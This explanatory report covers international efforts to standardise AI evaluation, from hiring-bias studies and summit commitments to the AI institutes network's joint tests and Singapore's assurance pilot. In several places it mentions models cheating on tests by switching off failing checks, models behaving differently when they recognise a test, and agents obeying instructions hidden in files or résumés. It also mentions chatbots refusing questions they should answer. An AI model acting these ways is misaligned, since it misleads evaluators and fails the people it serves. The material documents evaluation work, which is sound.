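# International collaboration on standards for evaluating frontier AI developers and enterprise AI applications

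## What is measured and what a standard is

AI standards are written agreements on how to build, test or manage artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and companies have been trying to agree on standards that apply across borders, so that a test result from one country is meaningful in another. Their efforts concern two kinds of organisation. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A far larger number of businesses and public bodies use applications, which are products or workflows built on one of those models for a particular purpose by adding data, instructions (prompts), filters and human checks.

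An evaluation is a structured test of a developer, a model or an application. Evaluators examine a developer to learn how it manages risk, how well it guards its technology and whether its public statements are true. They examine a model, meaning the trained AI before anyone builds it into a product, to learn what it can do. They examine an application to learn whether the product works safely where people use it.

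### One hiring tool at three levels

A firm that receives thousands of job applications might screen them with a vendor's software built on a frontier model. For each applicant, the software sends the model a job advertisement, a résumé and a set of instructions, and the model's answer determines whether a recruiter calls. Employers already screen people with AI on a large scale. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Virtually all Fortune 500 companies use that software.

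*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate audits for the developer, the model and the application, each with its own questions and kind of access.

An auditor examining a developer assesses whether its management deserves trust. The auditor checks who can stop a release, whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that let anyone who holds them run the model), and whether the company published its bad test results along with the good ones. This requires staff interviews, internal documents and training records. The hiring firm mainly needs to know whether it can believe what the developer has published about the model. Much of the rest concerns dangers that have little to do with recruitment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should also look at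 how a developer uses its models internally, because a model can do harm before any customer has it.

Someone testing the model asks what it can do and where it fails, without knowing what a customer will build. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing it on many possible uses and combining the results. They propose measuring performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. For the hiring tool, relevant tests might check whether the model reads a long résumé accurately and whether it obeys a hidden line in the document telling it to approve the candidate. General scores are limited evidence of how a model will perform in a specific use. TruthfulQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but Mökander and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may still be untruthful in a specialised field.

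An auditor of the application checks whether a hiring tool treats applicants lawfully when used with a particular firm's advertisements, prompts, cut-off and recruiters. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk.

A fair model does not necessarily make a fair hiring tool. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues doubted that testers could say much about unjust discrimination from the model alone, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and jurisdiction. Two later experiments provide some quantitative support for this doubt.

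Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender and differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and one of white Americans. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, favoured the white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured the Black-sounding names by a statistically significant margin, up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Among OpenAI's later models, one from 2024 favoured the Black-sounding names by 0.61 points and one from 2026 showed no measurable gap. A vendor that changes the model in its hiring product can therefore change how the product treats Black and white candidates, even if the recruiter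 sees the same interface.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models that showed almost no bias in a simple hiring test when the prompt told them not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Although the prompt still warned against discrimination, the same models now favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The models' written reasoning did not mention the bias and gave neutral-sounding justifications.

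Removing names did not reliably help either. A line mentioning an alumni group at Morehouse College, which has mostly Black students, was enough to bring a bias back. This matters because removing personal information is a natural precaution for vendors. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes software that does this before any model scores a résumé. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested are now more than a year old, and current ones may show smaller gaps or none. But several of the tested models passed in one setting and failed in another, and even one would be enough to show that a model's pass does not guarantee that an application built on it will pass.

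The inference also fails in the other direction. If an auditor finds that the hiring tool treats everyone alike, she has learned nothing about whether the same model would help a criminal write malicious software, or whether the developer could keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, in which an assessor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

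The levels depend on one another, though. Brundage and colleagues argue that nobody can fully trust an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model unless someone has also audited the underlying model or system. They add that each high-risk use still needs checks even if the developer has been audited. Mökander and colleagues propose sharing results in both directions, so that whoever audits the application learns the model's known limits and the developer receives records of what went wrong in use.

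### From advice to certificates

Electrical goods posed a similar problem decades ago, and most of the vocabulary of AI standards comes from testing them in laboratories. The table shows how each term applies to a kettle and how it might apply to the hiring tool.

| Term | Meaning | Kettle | Hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best practice | Published advice on method that has not been through a formal standards process | An engineer's guide to safe wiring | A testing institute's advice on checking a model for bias |
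| Standard | An agreed written specification, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | A limit on how hot the handle may get | An agreed way to construct matched résumés and report the gap |
| Regulation | A requirement that a government makes compulsory | A ban on selling kettles that give shocks | New York City's bias-audit law |
| Conformity assessment | The procedure for checking that something meets a standard or rule | A laboratory boils the kettle and measures the handle | An auditor runs the matched résumés through the tool |
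| Certification | An independent body's written statement that the thing passed | A safety certificate | A certificate for one version of the tool |
| Accreditation | An independent body's confirmation that a tester is competent and impartial | An inspector approves the laboratory | An inspector approves the bias auditor |
| Mutual recognition | One jurisdiction accepts test results or certificates from another | A kettle tested in Norway goes on sale in Japan without a second test | A regulator in Paris accepts an audit from New York |

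The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade treats standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2022). However, a legislature can make a voluntary standard compulsory.

Conformity assessment is the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, according to *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The object can be a product, a process or a whole organisation, so the same kind of assessment could in principle apply to an application, a model or a developer.

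It also matters who performs an assessment, and ISO/IEC defines three types of assessor. A developer that tests its own model performs a first-party assessment, even if it hires an outside consultant and controls the work. A customer who inspects a supplier is a second party. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. ISO/IEC counts regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, so a government institute that tests AI models to protect the public is arguably closer to a second party than to a third, even if it is fully independent of the companies.

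An audit does not have to end in a certificate. Mökander and colleagues point out that certification requires predefined standards and institutions that ensure the integrity of the process. Without a written requirement, an auditor can report findings but has nothing to certify against. A certificate does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

### What electrical safety shows

Makers of electrical goods once needed a separate safety approval in each country. *IECEE CB Scheme*, a page from the American electrical manufacturers' association NEMA, describes that process as difficult, slow and expensive. European countries began a scheme for recognising one another's certifiers, which became part of the IEC in 1985. Under this scheme, now called the CB scheme, a manufacturer takes a product such as a kettle to a certification body in one member country, and bodies in the other member countries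 accept the test report and certificate. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes the ideal as "one product, one test, one mark, where applicable".

The scheme had 54 member countries and 95 national certification bodies in 2025 and issued 134,387 certificates that year, according to IEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The United States joined in 1992. China's main certifier, CQC, has belonged for longer. It says it has been a member for 35 years and had just passed a new assessment under the scheme (CQC, 2025). Both countries belong despite their rivalry, and the assessments mean that members do not have to take one another's competence on trust.

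A common standard for AI evaluation would bring some of the same benefits, most obviously comparable results. Gao and colleagues report gaps of up to about 3 points by race and 5.8 points by gender, while Karvonen and Marks report racial and gender gaps of up to 12%. The two studies used different models, résumés and prompts, so an employer choosing between two hiring tools could not compare one study's figures with the other's. Agreed methods also reduce repeated testing, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives as a main reason for harmonising such checks in trade. For AI, the saving would go mostly to buyers without in-house experts, who could rely on a shared independent assessment of the model and spend their money on checking their own use of it.

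A standard can also produce evidence that a foreign regulator can accept. If the hiring firm has offices in New York and Paris, one well-documented test could serve the authorities in both cities. They would only have to agree on how to measure a gap, not on how large a gap breaks the law.

The comparison with kettles is limited because IECEE's scheme depends on the kettle in the shop matching the sample in the laboratory. A developer can change an AI model after the test, and a customer can rewrite the prompt the same day. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. AI tests also raise doubts about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. It is much less certain that a set of questions measures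 truthfulness, or that a set of paired résumés measures fairness, than that a thermometer on a kettle handle measures heat. If a standard fixed a poor test in place, everyone's results would be comparable but would not measure the intended property.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments took up the idea of common AI standards at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten companies and labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to discuss the testing of new models. China was not listed among the countries at that meeting. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, as saying of the developers that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

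The result was a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). In it, governments accepted a role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. They planned to share results with other countries where a model would be in use, as far as they safely could. They would also work towards shared testing methods and "develop in due course shared standards in this area". The statement set no date for this work and did not assign it to a particular body. Nearly all of the statement concerned models, and it mentioned applications only in a sentence on the responsibility of deployers and users for safe use.

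The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, focused on developers. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced that sixteen companies, this time including a Chinese one, Zhipu.ai, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds for the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies also agreed to take account of international standards as they emerged.

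These promises were more specific than anything from Bletchley, but they did not amount to a standard. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so two companies could both keep their promises while accepting quite different risks. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), included no provision for anyone to check compliance. Companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their risks. At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

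Government testing institutes, formal standards bodies such as ISO, and private auditors who examine the developers have since joined this work. The testing institutes formed an international network in 2024. Lawmakers and regulators in Europe, the United States, China and Singapore have been writing their own rules and guidance, and in late 2026 national leaders and diplomats again considered a common approach.

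## The network of government AI institutes

Britain and the United States created public institutes to test AI models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes and offices first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

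The members began with a mission statement, a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and the results of a first joint test. NIST, the US standards and measurement agency, lists these in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from the meeting.

### Dropping "safety"

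In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The regulatory news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but does not explain why "safety" was removed.

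The British and American institutes had already removed the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* described CAISI's aims in the Network as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Ten governments would struggle to agree on those aims, but they can all have an interest in measuring models well. The Network's new name probably describes the part of its original work that every member still wanted to do.

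Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. Neither government described any authority over the other members. AISI's main task for 2026 was to lead the drafting of detailed written guidance based on the members' discussions.

### Testing together

In the Network's first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD2.0 (questions about a given text) and MMMLU (general knowledge in fourteen languages). In the joint report, which NIST published, the members acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they went ahead to learn how to run a test together. Their experts met weekly to compare notes. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported one lesson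 from the exercise, that minor differences in method could affect the results.

The next exercise, in February 2025, had a cybersecurity strand and a larger one on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand, which Singapore led. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). They translated the prompts, in some cases only partly, into nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 more. Singapore put the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and people at the institutes then graded them again in their own languages.

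Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time and the other's 73.7%. Results were mostly slightly worse in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area. When Japan ran the tests itself, attacks on one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so a developer testing only in English would have missed most of that weakness.

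The human graders did not always agree. A model gave similar answers in French and English when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. A Canadian team pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another on several answers, and reviewers sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading. The grading model was less reliable than the human graders, disagreeing with them on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, most often because it accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

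Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, not from these disputes. Still, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concluded that institutes should set their grading criteria beforehand and use common testing software.

In July 2025 the Network turned to testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The United States did not take part. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages.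 Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests involving material that could lead the agent to cause harm, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of tweets to post, one of which contained a password.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the agents performed poorly. The larger of two models passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed between 14% and 35%. However, these figures reflect both unsafe behaviour and lack of skill. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some scenarios, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents made execution errors on about 30% of the harmless tasks. Grading was also harder. The two grading models disagreed with people on 15–36% and 23–41% of the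 tasks, compared with a maximum of 18.9% in the language exercise, although the models and tasks were different.

Korea and France also ran their own variations. Korea changed the setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared models of different sizes, and the larger ones generally passed more often. France tried a different model and rewrote the instructions for the grading model, which had been needlessly classifying tasks whose type the testers already knew.

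### Whether two institutes get the same answer

In joint testing, the institutes usually divided the work rather than repeating the same test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, worked out what each member did in the three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models, while others mostly translated, graded and analysed. Kenya progressed from grading answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise. There is no record that Canada did either, so national wealth cannot fully explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether either country had wanted a different role. They found no later published exercise by the Network.

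Singapore and Korea came closer to a real replication in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve office tasks, six from each institute, that an agent could complete only by handling confidential information. In one, the agent had to send a partner firm a summary of their last meeting, using notes that also discussed whether to sue that firm. Each institute built its own testing software and ran the same three models ten times on every task. The institutes used the same scoring criteria and grading model, but their tests differed in how the agent consulted a simulated user, in some of the tools and in how long a run could last.

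The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues concluded that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, but on this measure the two institutes' results mostly agree. Five of the six pairs of scores are within five points of each other, and both institutes ranked the models in the same order on each set of tasks. The exception is Model B's score on Singapore's tasks, which differs by 23 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, since the margin of error on a difference between two sets of 60 runs is at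 most about 18 points. The institutes' safety results were similar, with Model B leaking nothing in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's. But it completed the work correctly in 35 runs in Singapore and only 21 in Korea, so something in the Korean set-up made the job harder.

Similar totals can also hide differences that cancel out. On Korea's tasks, Model C met 89.7% of the criteria for correct work when Singapore ran the tests and 74.2% when Korea ran them. A buyer choosing among the three models would have picked the same one from either institute's totals, but a regulator that required an agent to succeed in half of its runs on Singapore's tasks would have passed Model B based on Singapore's results and failed it based on Korea's.

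### What the members agreed after San Diego

The members published their points of agreement in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There are eight:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match.
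- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should describe each test separately in their reports.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should state the uncertainty in their results and make test conditions resemble real ones.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to any of these commitments. The one to repeatable methods is probably the most demanding, because Singapore and Korea had trouble matching some results even after planning the work together.

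The members also listed five questions they had not settled. They were unsure whether every test needs a risk model, an account of how the ability being tested could lead to harm. They had not decided what evaluators should do first when resources are limited, how much they should publish about dangerous capabilities, or how flexible a report template should be. They agreed on the need to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but not on how to do it.

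### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first full guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, and addresses third-party evaluators. It covers only tests in which software or another model marks the answers, and it assumes that the evaluator uses an existing benchmark. Because it is a best practice and not a standard, nobody can certify a tester against it.

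Suppose a ministry hires a small testing firm to find out whether a new model is better at graduate-level science than the one its researchers already use.

The firm first writes down its objective, because later choices depend on it. For example, if the firm is comparing two models, it should treat both equally. If it is assessing whether criminals could misuse a model, it should make a serious attempt to bring out the most the model can do.

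Next the firm defines the construct, the ability it wants to measure. "Good at science" is too vague, so the firm has to say which subjects it includes, what it leaves out (laboratory skills, perhaps) and whether the ability has parts that need separate scores. It also has to justify the link between the test questions and the work the ministry's researchers do. If half the questions depend on reading a badly printed graph, the benchmark partly measures the ability to read poor images.

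The firm can then choose a benchmark. The Network suggests surveying public ones, many of which are ready to run in free testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Evaluators should read some of the questions themselves and check that the best models do not already score near the top, that there are enough questions, and that the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The Network also warns that evaluators who use automatic marking may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can mark easily instead of what they set out to measure.

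The protocol sets out how the test will run. The firm must mark both models' answers in exactly the same way, but it does not always have to ask the questions in the same way, since a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. If the ministry wants to know what each model can do, the firm may need a different prompt for each. If it wants to know how the models respond to the prompt its researchers already use, the firm should use that prompt for both.

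Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until a test shows what a model can do. Careless elicitation inflates scores. If an evaluator tries thirty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, part of that score is luck. The Network calls failure to keep tuning and final data apart "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for early exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set until tuning is over.

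The firm also has to record its settings, including how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, which company's servers run the model, and whether its safeguards are on. The firm should ask each question several times if it can afford to, because a model's answers can vary even when the randomness setting is at zero.

The Network advises starting with a small run to catch mistakes before the full run. Evaluators should keep complete logs of questions, answers and marks, and record the exact version of the model and of the test code. An outsider cannot tell from an average score alone why another institute got a different one.

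Debugging continues throughout the evaluation. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures, since a model may have given the right answer in the wrong format. Some models cheat, for instance by finding the answers online or switching off a check that they are failing. Others behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. The company hosting the model may also be running a degraded version, which is one reason to compare early results with the developer's published scores.

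### How much 50 questions can show

The recommended split makes the final score less precise. Suppose the benchmark has 200 questions and the firm keeps 25% of them, or 50, for the final score. The new model gets 40 right, which is 80%. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 80% plus or minus about 11 points. With all 200 questions, the margin would be about 5.5 points, because four times as many questions halve the error.

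Suppose a second institute tests the same model on 50 different questions and gets 36 right, or 72%. Both scores contain error, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about 17 points, larger than on either score alone. Even if the two institutes used the same method, chance would produce a gap of 8 points or more about one time in three, so they could not tell whether their methods really differed.

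Much of that noise comes from the questions, since one institute may have drawn a harder set. If both use the same 50, they face the same difficulty, and only the questions on which their results differ affect the gap. Suppose the model answers five questions correctly only at the first institute and one only at the second. The gap is again four questions, or 8 points, but the margin around it falls to about 9. The comparison is nearly twice as precise, but the margin is still slightly larger than the gap. With 200 shared questions and the same rate of disagreement, the margin would be just under 5 points, and the institutes could be fairly sure that their set-ups differed. Sharing questions makes the two results easier to compare, but it does not improve either institute's estimate of how good the model is at science in general.

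Where a benchmark has no official split, the Network tells evaluators to make their own and document it. Two institutes could follow this advice and end up with different final questions, since the Network does not require a shared set. They could avoid this by agreeing on a split in advance, but they would have to keep the questions from anyone training a model.

The proportions may not suit a benchmark this small. The Network calls them a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. If the firm tuned its prompts on 50 questions and kept 150 for the final score, its margin of error would be about 6.4 points. It would be more likely to choose a poor prompt, but this split may still be better for a simple question-and-answer test.

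### What the guidance leaves out

The document does not cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret the results. It excludes tests of agents, although the Network says that much of the advice applies to them. It excludes red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, and assessments that need specialists to judge professional-level work.

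These tests matter most for judging a frontier developer. Suppose a developer says its new model would not help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. A multiple-choice test can show how much the model knows about network security. An agent test would show whether it can carry out the break-in, and red-teaming would show whether a determined user can get past its refusals. An uplift study would show whether an amateur gets further with the model than with a search engine. Only a propensity evaluation would test whether the model might attack the hospital without being asked.

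Outsiders can therefore use the guidance to check whether a developer ran its question-and-answer tests competently. This is useful because a developer can make a model look harmless by testing it with poor prompts. The guidance is not a basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and it does not cover the company itself, including its security and its ability to stop a launch. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

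UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises essays that members have since written on three of the questions left open in February. Singapore's essay is about testing whole systems. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, because other people can neither trust nor compare results without that information. It makes exceptions for test questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and for successful jailbreaks. Publishing these could help an attacker, and could also spoil the test if they entered training data. The exceptions cover much of what governments most want to know about frontier models, so outsiders would often have to trust an institute's account of how it tested the most dangerous capabilities, without being able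 to repeat the test.

The French institute, INESIA, addresses how to evaluate AI with limited time, computing power, access and expertise. It advises evaluators to start by establishing what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. They should then run quick tests that need few resources, go deeper only where those reveal something, and be open about the limitations. This is sensible advice for the ministry's testing firm. If the ministry will buy the new model unless it is clearly worse than the old one, a rough comparison may be enough.

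### Agreement without a threshold

The Network may have made progress because its members can agree on a method without committing to a threshold for intolerable risk. Much of the record fits this explanation. The members left the interpretation of results out of their guidance, and the reports on the language and agent exercises did not reveal which model had earned which score. The EU, which has binding rules for AI models, and the United States, which wants voluntary standards, could both accept guidance that testers should keep good logs. In Seoul in 2024, ministers set out to develop shared risk thresholds within a year, but the Network has published none since.

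The explanation is incomplete, though. The members could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, even though a template commits nobody to a threshold either. The United States also stayed out of the agent exercise, which was explicitly about method. NIST's having a draft ready probably helped too, because it is easier for ten governments to amend a text than to write one. The agency remarked that the February consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

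Testing methods also involve some thresholds. The French and English graders disagreed about the copyright answer because they differed on how much detail makes an answer dangerous. In the agent exercise, partial completion of a criminal task counted as a failure, but some of the grading models passed agents that had started the crime and then stopped to ask a question. The institutes could settle such cases among specialists because no company's product depended on the outcome. If a government used the same scores to block a release, the developer would have a strong reason to contest each of these judgements.

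## Singapore's tests of AI applications

In February 2025, while the Network was testing models in ten languages, Singapore began a separate exercise with companies that already used AI in their work. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, paired organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with specialist testing firms. The government wanted this Global AI Assurance Pilot to shape future standards and to help a market for outside testing grow, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). (MDDI is the country's digital ministry.)

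Seventeen deployers and sixteen testing firms took part. About half were based in Singapore and the rest in Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). They came from about ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Changi Airport entered its chatbot for travellers, and Standard Chartered entered a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. In twelve of the seventeen, a person checked the output as part of the normal workflow. Every application had to be live or intended for live use, and an outside tester had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it.

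Each deployer decided which risks mattered. Most put inaccurate or incomplete answers first, but the details varied. A Malaysian customer-service chatbot could offend religious or racial sensitivities. The bank's email tool could break the rules on investment advice. The airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Testers used standard benchmarks in only five cases, because no public benchmark covers, for example, a particular bank's compliance manual. More often they simulated unusual situations, wrote questions specific to the application or attacked it. Most used both language models and people to mark the answers.

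### An interview scorer and a hospital summariser

Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, uses a language model to score applicants' answers to an employer's three most important interview questions. Only hiring managers see the scores. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI examined the system.

Fairly AI tested for bias by creating fictitious applicants who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers. It then calculated each group's impact ratio, which is the group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. It required a ratio of at least 80% (the four-fifths rule) and followed New York City's guidance on bias audits.

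The same percentage-point gap can pass or fail this test depending on what share of applicants succeed. If 50% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants succeed, the ratio is 94% and the tool passes. If the rates are 10% and 7%, the gap is still three points, but the ratio is 70% and the tool fails. Two auditors could therefore disagree about which of two tools is fairer if one reports gaps in percentage points, as Gao and colleagues did, and the other reports ratios. Because the applicants' answers are identical, the test measures only the tool's reaction to an applicant's stated race or sex, not whether it marks down ways of speaking that are more common in one group.

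To check quality, Fairly AI wrote good and bad answers and required the good ones to score above the average and the bad ones below it. It also compared the tool's scores with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. These checks are fairly weak. A tool could separate excellent answers from terrible ones while ranking those in between almost at random, and two models can agree without either picking people who go on to do the job well. Fairly AI left security out because the tool is for internal use, but applicants write the text it scores and could hide instructions in it.

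The second case was a medical application at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. It summarised reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and used American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital had been grading the summaries with a popular off-the-shelf metric but was not sure it could rely on the scores. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the testing firm SoftServe replaced the single grade with separate checks on about 100 anonymised past reports.

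Medical experts and hospital staff first recorded the correct answers. SoftServe then compared these with the application's recommendation and the eight facts it had extracted from each report, such as the number and size of polyps. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as ordinary computer code, which could work out the recommendation implied by the extracted facts. It used simpler checks to look for contradictions, such as a report that recorded no growths of a certain type but still gave the size of the largest one.

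Sometimes the application got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation. This can happen when either of two findings is enough to call for the same early follow-up. A tester who checked only the recommendations would have marked such a case as correct, though the same mistake might have given another patient the wrong date.

The exercise took the hospital and SoftServe about 30 hours, but 100 reports were too few to establish how reliable the application was. If it made a mistake in 3% of all reports, it would have about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). SoftServe also thought the sample was too small to capture the variety of real reports.

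### What the pilot found, and its limits

The Straits Times reported, citing the organisers' statement, that experts were essential at every stage. They had to choose the risks, label the test data, check the automatic graders and interpret the results. They also had to catch metrics that measured the wrong thing. For example, a standard score for a medical summary might give every fact equal weight, though leaving out the number of polyps could make the summary useless. "Faithfulness" also has two common meanings. One grader may require a source document to support each statement, while another requires only that the document does not contradict it.

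Thirteen of the seventeen deployers and their testers had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Automatic grading was also difficult. PwC, which tested two banks' applications, points out in the AI Verify Foundation report that a grading model is fast and does not tire, but its reasoning is hard to audit and its grades depend heavily on the prompt. Most testers had people check a sample of the grades. This seems to have been a sensible precaution, since grading models' results often differed from people's in the Network's exercises.

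Most of the pilot's tests were too small to find rare failures. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates in the same report. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent prompts is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is about 37% for 10,000 prompts and 0.01% for 92,000. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred prompts, which would reveal such a failure only about 3% of the time.

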